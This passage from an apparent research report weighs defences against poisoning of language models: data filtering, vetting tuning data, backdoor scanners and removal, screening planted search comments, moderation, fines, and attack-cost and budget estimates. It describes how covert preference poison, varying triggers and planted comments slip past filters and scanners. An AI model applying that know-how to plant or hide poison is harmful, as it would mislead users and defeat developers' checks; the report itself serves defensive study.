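The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with enough listed terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter model did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data. It also resisted attempts to teach it the biology that the filter had removed, through 10,000 steps of further training.

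Subject filtering wouldn't carry over easily to poison. A planted page about winter tyres has the same subject as a genuine one, so the filter would remove both or neither. An attacker who knew the filter's listed terms could also avoid them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write toxic text. If they are right, filtering might keep out an obscure false fact but would be less effective against a preference for a brand.

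### Vetting tuning data

Tuning sets are small enough for a language model to read every example. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) first tried this on an ordinary backdoor with an odd trigger word. A language-model judge and a simple check for unusual word frequencies each caught all the poisoned examples. On clean data, the judge wrongly removed 7.8% of examples and the word check 3.6%. At those rates, a tuning set of 52,000 examples would lose about 4,100 good ones to the judge or 1,900 to the word check.

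The researchers then built poison that is much harder to detect. They told a model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to everyday instructions. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers looked harmless, yet models tuned on them often named the target when asked for their favourite country. The filters caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of these examples, no better than the rate at which they wrongly flagged clean data. The 5.8% came from a judge that knew the target and exactly how the attack worked.

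Having another model paraphrase every answer helped more. Averaged over the four targets, the rate at which GPT-4.1 named the target fell from 57% to 39%, and GPT-4.1 Mini's rate fell from 60% to 33%. Draganov and colleagues call the reduction marginal, which understates it. The effect varied by target, however, and for one target GPT-4.1 Mini's rate rose.

This method also requires the attacker to supply a large share of the data. The main experiments used only poisoned examples. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples. Developers can therefore weaken this attack by mixing data from several suppliers, but mixing does little against backdoors that need only a few dozen examples.

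Poison can also be rare and ordinary-looking. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 planted examples, meant to help extract private tuning data, into 5,040 legitimate maths examples. The filters tested were three programs that look for unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most versions of these filters found none of the planted examples.

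### Scanning a finished model

Developers can also test for poison after training, since the model's behaviour may reveal poison that they missed in the data. Draganov and colleagues asked their tuned models directly about their favourite things and had another model judge the answers. The judge flagged something suspicious in every test of a model with a planted preference, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. This questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

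Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner searches for the trigger. A model often memorises some of its poisoned examples, so the scanner has it generate text freely and looks for recurring fragments. It then tests which fragments change the model's behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always give the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

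Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were as high as 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rate matters a great deal if backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, it would flag nearly 60 clean models for each poisoned one it caught, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

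Attackers could respond with triggers that vary or consist of a general theme. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's starting assumption, and generating many more texts might produce better clues.

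A developer who finds the part of a model that recognises a trigger can't necessarily remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. It found internal features that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but switching many of them off rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off certain other features, in the main channel that carries information between the model's layers, could suppress it.

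### What treatment does to a clean model

A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it, for example by training the model further on clean data or by deleting the parts that seem to respond to a trigger. Papers on these methods usually report how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. But the same method might also make a clean model less accurate, so that figure doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing the backdoor.

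Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, add a control to measure the general damage. They train a twin in the same way with almost no poison (ten images or fewer), too little to create a backdoor, and give both models the same treatment. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of a container that a scale subtracts:

reported cost = poisoned model's accuracy before treatment − its accuracy after

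tare = clean twin's accuracy before treatment − its accuracy after

The experiment tested eight treatments on models that classify small images, using a simple backdoor and eleven random seeds. Seven of the treatments lowered the clean twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined most of the twins. Further training on clean images lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by 1.01 points and the clean twin's by 0.13. A treatment called SAU did more harm to the clean twin, lowering its accuracy by 2.70 points, compared with 1.39 for the poisoned model.

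The clean twins started about two points more accurate than the poisoned models, so they had more accuracy to lose. Subtracting the tare from the reported accuracy loss therefore mixes the effect of that head start with the effect of removing the backdoor, and Xu and colleagues say they can't separate the two. A negative result doesn't mean that removing the backdoor improved accuracy. Their method measures the general accuracy loss from a treatment well, but it can't isolate the part caused by removing the backdoor.

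The starting accuracy can even depend on a setting unrelated to poison. Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the final model more accurate. BackdoorBench, a standard benchmark for these treatments, omits this step for three of its 16 attacks. Treatment then completes the training, so it seems to improve the model. For one of these attacks, three treatments raised the clean twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 after the researchers corrected the setting. They also read 48 papers on defences in full and found two whose claims of removing backdoors without losing accuracy depended on the faulty settings.

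The tare matters most to a developer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected loss from treating it is

expected loss = (1 − *p*) × tare + *p* × reported cost

With *p* at 1%, the loss would be about 2.7 points for SAU and about 0.14 for further training, almost exactly their tares. If every model is treated as a precaution, most of the loss is therefore damage to clean models. Testing first helps only if the test is accurate. Neural Cleanse, for example, repairs a model only if its detector finds a trigger, but the detector reported a trigger in 5 of the 11 clean twins.

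The cheaper treatments also fail against many backdoors. Further training and two other methods removed the simple backdoor in all 33 runs, but they succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs with four other kinds, so an attacker who can choose the backdoor would use one of those four.

Language models may lose more accuracy to these defences than image classifiers do. In an exploratory check by Xu and colleagues, two treatments lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of general knowledge by about 11.5 points, and the results imply that a clean copy of the model would have lost about 10. They base no claim on this check because they ran the treatments at settings unsuitable for real use. But ordinary tuning can do similar harm, as it did when Souly and colleagues tuned a Llama model on clean data.

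### Blocking and screening search results

Cleaning the training data doesn't protect a model from pages it reads while answering. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous biological information when it was in the prompt. Companies that run search agents therefore need separate defences. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three kinds in their study of the WARP attack.

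The bluntest defence is to ignore sites where the public can post. The researchers blocked eight of them, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran one agent, Co-STORM, on all 176 questions. Blocking stops every attack through those sites, but the agent didn't look for replacements, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Its reports shrank from 547 words to 514. A model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and their score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

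The researchers write in the abstract that blocking degrades the reports, which is strong wording for a 0.04-point drop. They argue that the grader mostly rewards good writing, so its scores may not fall when first-hand experience is missing. This is plausible, since former customers may explain how to cancel a Comcast contract better than Comcast does. But the test doesn't measure that loss, and having human readers compare the reports would be a better way to assess it. The loss could also be larger for OmniThink, which reads fewer pages. Attackers could get around the block by moving to forums that aren't on the list or publishing their own pages.

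A company could instead have a language model check each search result for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11% to the number of times the three agents call a model, and checking every page would add 33% to 61%. The researchers calculated the extra calls but not how much poison the checks would catch. Detecting manipulation is hard because honest people also recommend products. Training a small, cheap classifier to do it would require a collection of real and planted posts, which doesn't exist yet.

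Simple statistical filters failed to separate planted text from ordinary text. Some older attacks on retrieval used garbled text, which a filter can spot by its high perplexity. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov used three measures of this kind to compare 300 planted snippets with 300 ordinary ones of similar length. The planted snippets were slightly more predictable than what people normally write online, so a filter for strange text would remove ordinary posts first. Filtering out the most predictable text instead wouldn't help much. The best of the three measures would pick the planted snippet out of a pair, one planted and one ordinary, about 68% of the time, and an attacker could evade it by making the text less predictable.

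They also tried to spot manipulation in the finished report. Poisoned reports were very similar to clean reports on the same question, with an average score of 0.86 for Co-STORM on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning. Clean reports on different wordings of a question scored only 0.72 against each other. Two clean reports on exactly the same question would have been a better baseline, but the comparison still shows how little an attack changes the report. A company in normal operation also has no clean report to compare with.

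The choice of model may protect users more than any of these filters, since some of the models that Chen, Ren and colleagues tested almost never recommended a planted product. A stronger model may cost more per answer, but it needs no list of blocked sites. A model that rarely recommends planted products may still mention them.

### Moderators, search engines and the law

Moderators can remove a planted comment before an agent finds it. After a draft of the WARP study came out, several communities that had seen such attacks changed how they moderate. Nobody has measured whether the changes worked. Volunteers do much of the moderation, and AI companies and their users get part of the benefit.

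Moderation varies so much that attackers can look for places where it is weak. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov cite research showing that Reddit communities with well-established rules correct misinformation more often, while others regularly upvote it. They also mention a Chinese Wikipedia editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history over more than a decade before being exposed in 2022.

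Search engines can demote or remove whole pages and sites. Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have covered pages mass-produced to manipulate rankings and expired domains bought for the same purpose. Many of the sites that GEO sellers and propagandists build fall under these policies. The policies are less useful against a planted comment, because demoting the page would also punish the forum and everyone else who posted there. They may also have a limited effect on AI answers, since Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary search results draw on largely different sources.

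The law can make manipulation less profitable even if some attempts go undetected. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans the sale and purchase of fake reviews and allows fines for people who knowingly break it. Such a rule could cover a GEO seller who posts invented customer experiences, but would not cover one who publishes a flattering, truthful article.

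Fines would have to be large if regulators rarely catch anyone. For example, a Chinese seller with 200 clients who each buy one three-month subscription at 3,600 yuan would take in 720,000 yuan. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the fine would have to be 14.4 million yuan for the expected penalty to equal that revenue. At a 50% chance, 1.44 million would be enough. Sellers who advertise on ordinary shopping sites are easy to find, so a high chance of punishment is realistic for them, but strict enforcement might push them to advertise privately or move abroad.

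### Costs and effects side by side

The table covers the main defences. Its figures come from different experiments, so they don't show how the defences rank against each other.

| Defence | Who pays | Protection | Loss or cost | How attackers could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes for image datasets | Dataset makers and downloaders | Stops all later swaps | 1.8 of 2.9 million live images | Plant images before hashing |
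| One-day hold on Wikipedia snapshots | Wikimedia | Catches an estimated 90% of vandalism, up from 50% | One day's delay | Pick neglected articles, repeat edits |
| Stripping comments or downgrading open pages | Model developers | Untested | Honest discussion, amount unknown | Buy accounts, use other pages |
| Rewriting web text | Model developers | Removes about 99% of gibberish and 35% of planted claims | Not measured | Write fluent claims, use natural triggers |
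| Filtering by subject | Model developers | Untested on poison | About 1% of training compute, 8.4% of documents | Avoid listed terms |
| Filtering tuning data | Model developers | Catches 100% of a crude backdoor, under 6% of covert poison | 4% to 8% of clean examples | Write harmless-looking examples |
| Paraphrasing tuning data | Model developers | Cuts a covert preference by a third to a half | Not measured | Supply more of the data |
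| Scanning for backdoors | Developers or model users | Finds 36 of 41 poisoned models | No false alarms on 13 clean models | Use varying or thematic triggers |
| Treating the model (image classifiers) | Model developers | Removes simple backdoors, often fails on others | 0.13 to 5.70 points on a clean twin | Choose a resistant backdoor |
| Blocking sites with public posts | AI companies and users | Stops attacks through those sites | 0.04 points out of 5 in report quality | Post elsewhere |
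| Screening search results with a model | AI companies | Not measured | 7% to 61% more model calls | Imitate honest recommendations |
| Filtering by perplexity | AI companies | Removes honest posts first | Honest posts | No change needed |
| Moderation | Site owners and volunteers | Not measured | Moderators' time | Find weakly moderated communities |
| Fines for sellers | Regulators and courts | Not measured | Cost of enforcement | Advertise privately, move abroad |

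## The stages compared, and where a defender's next dollar does most

A developer choosing between these defences needs to know which attacks achieve the most for the least money. No study has compared the stages on one scale. The estimates below combine different researchers' measurements with a few simple assumptions, so they are rough and untested.

They start from the price of a comment. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports that 121 euros bought 17,442 fake comments on advertisements that the researchers had placed on social networks, an average of 0.7 euro cents each, or slightly under one US cent. Results varied widely by platform, with sellers delivering more than three times the expected number on Instagram and none on TikTok. In an earlier round of the same yearly test, NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Riga, got 3,530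 comments in a 300-euro order that also included likes, views and followers, so a comment cost at most 8.5 euro cents. A range of 1 to 5 US cents covers the newest price and the 2022 price that the University of Cambridge cites. Both prices are for social media, not for scattered websites.

### What a backdoor costs

Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their gibberish backdoor. At HalfLife's inclusion rate for pages with comments, getting that many included would take about 6,300 comments, which would cost $63 to $315 at 1 to 5 cents each.

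In this sum, a comment is equal to a poisoned document, but the documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the comments about 50. To plant the same amount of text, the attacker would need 8,400 surviving comments and would have to post about 212,000, at a cost of 2,100 to 10,600 dollars. A stricter filter would raise the price. HalfLife's filters passed 5.5% of pages with planted comments, while the DCLM filters pass 0.2% of ordinary web pages. If the DCLM filters also passed 0.2% of pages with planted comments, the attacker would have to post 5.8 million comments, at a cost of 58,000 to 290,000 dollars.

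Filters and moderators are also more likely to remove gibberish than the tidy questions and answers that HalfLife tracked. The estimate therefore ranges from 63 dollars, which is right only if every assumption favours the attacker, to nearly 300,000 dollars. This particular backdoor might not get through however much the attacker spends.

### What a changed preference costs

The cost of changing a model's preferences depends mainly on whether the absolute amount of poisoned text matters or its share of the corpus. If the share matters, the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001%, would come to 150 million tokens in a corpus of 15 trillion, or 3 million comments. For that many to survive, the attacker would have to post about 76 million, which would cost $760,000 to $3.8 million. A recent Common Crawl archive has only about 73 million pages that take comments, so the attacker would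 have to comment on all of them, and twice on some.

If the number of tokens matters, rather than their share of the corpus, the attacker might need only the 520,000 tokens that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model. That takes about 263,000 posted comments, for 2,600 to 13,000 dollars. The results before tuning fit this reading better, but that model's corpus had only about 52 billion tokens. It is a guess that the same number would be enough for a corpus nearly 300 times larger, and if the guess is wrong, the price would be higher by the same factor.

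The attacker gets little for the money in either case. After clean instruction tuning, the shift in that model was only 2.3 percentage points. When the poison was formatted as questions and answers, like HalfLife's comments, instead of as chat transcripts, the remaining shift was 2.2 points, even at a poisoning rate a hundred times higher.

Models for smaller languages may be cheaper to influence because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can more easily saturate the web text in those languages. If a language made up a thousandth of the corpus, and only the attacker's share of that language's text mattered, the attacker would need 76,000 comments instead of 76 million, at a cost of 760 to 3,800 dollars. This assumes that the filters treat the language no worse than English, and nobody has tested whether one language's text behaves like a separate corpus.

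### One comment compared with millions

An attack through search doesn't need this volume. In the WARP tests by Zhang and colleagues, altering one page made Co-STORM name an invented product in 31% of reports, or 10% for the more varied questions about supplements. At the prices above, an account and a comment cost well under a dollar. Finding the right page and writing the text might take an hour, which adds 20 dollars at an assumed hourly wage.

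The attacks reach very different numbers of people, so a useful comparison is how many relevant questions users must ask before an attack pays for itself:

questions needed = attacker's outlay ÷ (value of a changed answer × share of answers changed)

The table uses the tyre promoter's gain of 10 cents per changed answer throughout.

| Attack | Outlay | Share of answers changed | Questions needed |
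|---|---|---|---|
| One comment that agents read through search | $1 to $21 | 10% to 31% | 33 to 2,100 |
| Two poisoned sessions in a shopping agent's tuning data | $450 to $900, plus access | 84% | 5,400 to 10,700, plus access |
| Comments in a pretraining corpus, if the count matters | $2,600 to $13,000 | 2.3% | 1.1 to 5.7 million |
| Comments in a pretraining corpus, if the share matters | $760,000 to $3.8 million | 2.3% | 330 million to 1.7 billion |

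The fine-tuning row uses the sneaker-buying agent that Muhamed and colleagues poisoned, and assumes that a clean agent would almost never have picked the attacker's item. The cost covers only the computing needed to find two strong examples. If getting those examples into someone's fine-tuning data cost 10,000 dollars, the attack would need about 120,000 more questions.

Even at its most expensive, the search comment needs about a five-hundredth as many questions as the cheapest pretraining attack. The gap is smaller with newer models. When Chen, Ren and colleagues put planted pages among the top search results, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the attacker's product only 0.8% of the time. At that rate, and with the supplement test's 21.5% exposure, a 21-dollar comment would need about 120,000 questions, still far fewer than a million. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the product, so the promoter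 would earn nothing from targeting it.

The backdoor isn't in the table because the tyre promoter has no use for one.

### Speed, persistence and the risk of discovery

An attack through search can work within a day, while poison in a pretraining corpus takes months to reach users. The attacker can't correct the poison in the meantime. Tuning data probably falls in between, since developers tune more often than they pretrain.

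A planted comment works through search only while it is online. Four weeks after buying fake engagement, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that between 43% (on X) and 100% (on Bluesky) of it was still there. These figures include likes and shares, and a well-moderated forum would probably remove a planted comment sooner. But once a crawler has copied the page, deleting the comment doesn't remove it from the archive. Developers can train on old archives for years, so one successful planting could affect several models from several companies. This persistence is the best argument for poisoning a corpus, and it would lower the figures in the table for an attacker who can wait.

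The large attacks are harder to hide. In the Riga centre's test, about 30,000 fake accounts delivered about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views, or 3.3 actions each. At that ratio, 6,300 comments would take about 1,900 accounts, which could easily go unnoticed among millions of websites, while the 76 million comments would take 23 million. A single comment in a Reddit thread attracts less attention, but investigators can easily find it if an assistant cites the thread. Outsiders can't see poisoned tuning data, but the company that owns it may know exactly who contributed each example, so a contractor's employee has more reason to fear punishment than an anonymous commenter.

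### How much protection is worth buying

Suppose a developer's last 1,000 dollars spent on filtering prevents 1,500 dollars of loss, while the last 1,000 spent on screening search results prevents 4,000. Moving 1,000 dollars from filtering to screening then prevents about 2,500 dollars more. The developer should keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each defense prevents the same loss, and should stop adding money when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of loss. The next dollar can prevent little loss even when it is spent on the most serious threat.

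Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned this into a model. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra security, and *L* the loss from a success multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. If a company spends *z* dollars, the chance of success falls to *S*(*z*, *v*), and

net benefit = [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

In one of their examples, *L* is 400,000 dollars and spending 100,000 halves the chance of success. If that chance starts at 50%, the expected loss is 200,000 dollars. The best amount to spend is 41,421 dollars, about 21% of the expected loss, which lowers the chance to 35%. Beyond that point another dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the company should accept the remaining risk.

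For two broad families of the function *S*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one family, very exposed information is also very expensive to protect. In one of their examples, with *L* again at 400,000 dollars, a company should spend nothing if an attack's chance of success is below about 10% or above about 70%. They illustrate the upper range with a secret already known to so many people that watching employees would achieve little. A developer that tried to stop strangers from writing on the web would have the same problem, and would do better to spend the money on its own filters.

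The 37% limit is less general than people who quote it may assume. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives cases within the model where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss, and cases where it approaches 100% after one technical condition is relaxed. The best amount can get that high if every dollar removes the same amount of risk until none is left. If $99 would then remove a $100 expected loss entirely, spending $99 is worthwhile.

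Gordon and Loeb also assume a single threat, no fixed costs, and a company that cares only about average losses. None of these assumptions holds for data poisoning. For instance, the training material for O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter cost more than $200,000 before the filter removed any documents. With a fixed cost that large, the best choice may be to spend well over 37% of the expected loss or to spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb explicitly exclude catastrophic losses from their model, because a company facing ruin would pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

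### Who has a reason to pay

Many people could protect a corpus, but each would prefer that someone else did. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that the level of protection depends on how their efforts combine. If a city's safety depends on the total strength of its wall, the person who gains most relative to the cost does all the building. If it depends on the wall's lowest point, the person who gains least relative to the cost sets the height for everyone, because building higher elsewhere adds no safety. Adding people tends to make the city safer in the first case and less safe in the second.

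A backdoor attacker needs perhaps 6,300 of the 73 million web pages that take comments. If the owners of 99% of those pages closed their comments, the remaining 730,000 would still be more than enough for that attacker, but far too few for an attack that needs 76 million comments on separate pages. Better moderation across the web therefore protects against attacks that need a large share of the corpus, but does very little against attacks that need only a small number of pages.

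Inside the developer's pipeline, one good defence can make up for several bad ones, because an attacker's text has to get past every stage. Varian calls this a "best shot" system, since only the greatest effort counts. Site owners and Common Crawl can then leave the work to the developer. Even if the developer is the cheapest defender, this is inefficient, because the developer weighs only its own losses and so does too little.

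Varian proposes charging the party that can protect the system most cheaply for the losses others suffer when protection fails. For weakest-link systems, he instead recommends a standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it. For makers of comment software, the standard could be that new sites require an account by default. He also warns that generous compensation can give people a reason to get injured. For example, a user who could collect damages for every wrong answer might seek them out.

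In a short section on adversaries, Varian considers a case where only the difference between the attacker's and defender's efforts matters. If the defender's cost is a smaller share of its possible loss than the attacker's cost is of its possible gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the defender's share is larger, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps going anyway. A modest defence may therefore be enough against tyre promoters, who earn 10 cents per changed answer, but hardly affect a government that values the result at millions.

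### Blocking payments instead of text

Sellers and fraudsters also have to collect payment, and in email spam this was the hardest part of the business to replace. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010. They traced the domain names and servers behind the advertised shops, then bought goods to see which banks took the payments.

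A new domain name cost less than a dollar, and criminals sold access to hijacked computers for $5 to $200 per thousand. Blocking either did spammers little lasting harm. But three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payment for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many shops switched banks in that time, but almost always to one the study had already identified, and only one new bank appeared.

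The researchers proposed, but did not test, having American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on a list. A few test purchases could keep the list up to date faster than the spammers could find new banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

The approach would suit cases of fake support numbers, where call centres charge victims' cards. Investigators could call the numbers and trace the charges, but nobody has published such a study, so the number of banks involved is unknown. Chinese GEO sellers advertise on a few large shopping sites, which could refuse their listings. That could keep the sellers from collecting money from clients, even if assistants would still believe their articles.

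Payments to the people who sell comments and accounts are harder to cut off, because most sellers take cryptocurrency. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues could reliably trace only four of ten payments from start to finish. One Russia-based seller received about $265,000 in two years, roughly a third of the lowest price for the 76 million comments, so an order that size might be too large for a seller like this one. Blocking payments does nothing against saboteurs or governments, who don't collect money from the people they influence.

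Phone numbers are another bottleneck, because most fake accounts need one. According to the University of Cambridge, in April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and a Russian ban on registering accounts for others led sellers to suspend Russian verifications that September. Higher verification prices would mainly hurt bulk attacks. If verification everywhere cost the Japanese average of $4.93, and each of 6,300 comments needed its own account, the accounts would cost about $31,000, compared with $1,600 at the American price. The promoter who needs one account for one comment would pay about $5 more and could still expect a profit.

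### Filters that attackers can predict

A defence that works today may stop working once attackers learn how it behaves. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, model this as a game in which the defender chooses how strict a filter to use. The filter treats training examples as points and removes those too far from the centre of the data. Poison does more damage the farther out it is, so the attacker places it just inside the filter's limit. The defender can then catch it by tightening the filter slightly, and the attacker responds by moving the poison inwards. Tightening also discards honest data, so once the poison is close enough to the centre to do little damage, the defender does better to loosen the filter again.

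Except in rare cases, no pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side can gain by changing its choice. A stable solution exists if both sides choose at random among several settings with the right probabilities. The attacker then can't predict the defender's limit, so a point placed far out risks removal.

The researchers tested this on 4,601 emails, training a spam detector on 70% of them and letting the attacker control 20% of the training data. With a filter that switched between two settings, removing 5.8% of the data about half the time and 15.7% the rest, the detector was 85.6% accurate. With three settings, accuracy rose to 86.1%, a difference too small to mean much on one dataset.

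The setting differs greatly from a language model's corpus, where no commenter controls 20% of the data and a polite comment about tyres would not lie far from the centre of the data. But developers can still expect attackers to adjust to any fixed rule they discover. A budget should therefore include the cost of updating a filter, and should assume that the filter stops less poison from attackers who know about it.

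### A budget for a model developer

All the figures in this example are invented, including the shares prevented in the table. A developer's assistant gives a billion search-based answers a year. Planted text changes one in 1,000 of them, and each changed answer does an average of 2 dollars of harm, so the expected loss is 2 million dollars. There is also a 0.5% chance of a tuning backdoor that would cost 20 million dollars and a 0.1% chance of a pretraining backdoor that would cost 100 million. Each adds 100,000 dollars of expected loss.

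| Defence | Cost | Expected loss it addresses | Share prevented | Loss prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting tuning data | $20,000 | $100,000 | 50% | $2.50 |
| Screening user-generated search results | $450,000 | $2 million | 40% | $1.78 |
| Stripping comments from the corpus | $50,000 | $100,000 | 60% | $1.20 |
| Running a classifier over the whole corpus | $120,000 | $100,000 | 30% | $0.25 |

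Two of the costs are partly based on measurements. Running 15 trillion tokens through a filter like the one O'Brien and colleagues built would cost roughly $80,000 to $160,000. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, screening user-generated pages added 7% to 11% to the number of model calls. At that rate, a developer that spends $5 million a year on search-based answers would spend another $350,000 to $550,000 a year on screening.

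On these numbers, the developer should vet the tuning data first, then screen search results, then strip comments, and leave out the classifier. Screening prevents by far the most loss in total, 800,000 dollars, though vetting prevents more per dollar. Screening every search result instead of only user-generated pages took 33% to 61% more model calls in the tests, so it would cost at least another 1.1 million dollars. Only 1.2 million dollars of loss from search would remain after the narrower screening, so the wider screening would have to prevent almost all of it to be worth buying.

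The ranking depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. If screening stops less than 22.5% of the harm from planted search results, it costs more than it saves. It is also a much worse investment for the developer if users bear most of the harm. A developer that bears only a tenth of that harm would save 18 cents for each dollar spent on screening, and would buy it only if the law or its customers required it.

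A rare but catastrophic backdoor would change the order. If its probability stays at 0.1%, stripping comments overtakes screening once the backdoor would cost more than about 150 million dollars, and the classifier overtakes screening at about 710 million. If the backdoor could make agents run an attacker's program on customers' computers and the damage came to 10 billion dollars, stripping comments would prevent 120 dollars of loss per dollar spent, and the classifier 25. But if the probability of that backdoor were one in a million, the expected loss would be 10,000 dollars and neither defence would pay for itself.

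The experiments don't show which probability is closer to the truth. Hu and colleagues failed to plant such a command with 250 documents and succeeded with about 500,000, which contained 100 million tokens. If the same count worked in a larger corpus, planting that much text through comments would take about 51 million comments and cost 0.5 to 2.5 million dollars. A tyre promoter would never pay this, but a government might, and it could also use code repositories or its own websites, where stripping comments would give no protection. So the assumed 60% protection is probably too high against the attacker who matters most here. A developer worried about catastrophe would have to cover several routes at once and test the finished model, even though some of that spending would look wasteful by the 37% rule.

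### A budget for a company with its own documents

Suppose an insurer's assistant answers staff questions from an internal collection, to which employees add 10,000 documents a year. Each year there is a 5% chance that somebody plants a false document, for instance through a hijacked account, which would cost the insurer $1 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year.

The insurer could have a language model check each new document. At an assumed cent per document, this would cost 100 dollars a year, but most of the expense comes from false alarms. When Draganov and colleagues vetted tuning data, a judge model wrongly flagged 7.8% of clean examples. At that rate, an employee would have to review 780 harmless documents a year, which costs 2,600 dollars at five minutes each and 40 dollars an hour. If the check catches 30% of planted documents, it prevents 15,000 dollars of loss for 2,700 dollars,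 or about $5.60 of loss for each dollar spent.

It could also limit who may add documents and require a second person's approval, for an assumed $10,000. If this stops 60% of attacks, it prevents $30,000 of loss on its own, or $3 per dollar spent. After the automatic check has removed part of the risk, this second measure prevents only $21,000, or $2.10 per dollar spent. Both measures are still worth buying, and together they cost about 25% of the original expected loss.

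Opening the collection to outsiders could reverse this. If the assistant also reads customers' emails and suppliers' manuals, an attacker can submit text without breaking any rule, and limits on employees might stop only 10% of attacks. With the automatic check already in place, those limits would cost 10,000 dollars and prevent 3,500 dollars of loss. The insurer would do better to keep outside text in a separate collection and stop the assistant from relying on it for decisions about money.

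Poison in the underlying model matters much less to this insurer. Suppose the model has a one in 10,000 chance of containing a harmful backdoor, which would also cost a million dollars, and a scan costs 5,000 dollars. Even if the scan works as well as Microsoft's did on small models, finding 36 of 41, it prevents only 88 dollars of expected loss. The scan would pay for itself only if the possible damage exceeded about 57 million dollars, which is conceivable if the assistant can approve claims or run programs. Limiting those powers would probably be cheaper.

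But if 1,000 companies in the insurer's position use the same model, one scan would prevent 88,000 dollars of expected loss among them. Each company would still lose money by paying for the scan alone, so none has a reason to do so. Either the developer would have to run the scan or the customers would have to share the cost.

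## What openness about pipelines gives attackers and defenders

A developer can also change what an attack costs by publishing more or less about its pipeline. It can disclose where its data comes from, how its filters work, when it crawls, and how websites can recognise its crawler, and it can release the finished model's weights. Researchers separately choose whether to publish the attacks they find. Some of these disclosures can help attackers and others help defenders, so a developer can decide on each one separately.

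### When secrecy works

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised anyone using a cipher to assume the enemy knows how it works, so that its security depends only on the key. Users can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the cipher is slow and expensive.

Armies often hide their defences. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains when this helps with the example of a pit covered by leaves on the path to a house. A burglar who doesn't know about the pit may fall in, but one who survives will step around it next time and can tell others where it is. Hiding a defence therefore works best against a first attack. It can keep working if the owner fills in old pits and digs new ones between attacks, because the burglars' knowledge goes out of date. A hidden camera also keeps working, since burglars can pass it many times without learning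 that it is there.

One variable in Swire's model of disclosure is how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Someone who plants a comment for a search agent can ask the agent a few days later whether it worked, so secrecy about the agent soon loses its value. An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus waits months for a single result and may never find out why an attack failed. Open filters remove part of that disadvantage, because the attacker can run them privately as often as they like.

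Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of Swire's 2004 paper, also explains that disclosure tends to help only the attackers in a military setting, where commanders know who their own people are and can order them to improve the defences. Disclosure helps defenders more when a system has many outside users and nobody can reach only the friendly ones or make them act. Public training data fits the second description. The maker of an image dataset doesn't know everyone who has downloaded it, and can't warn them about a weakness without also telling attackers.

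### Why open and closed systems can be equally secure

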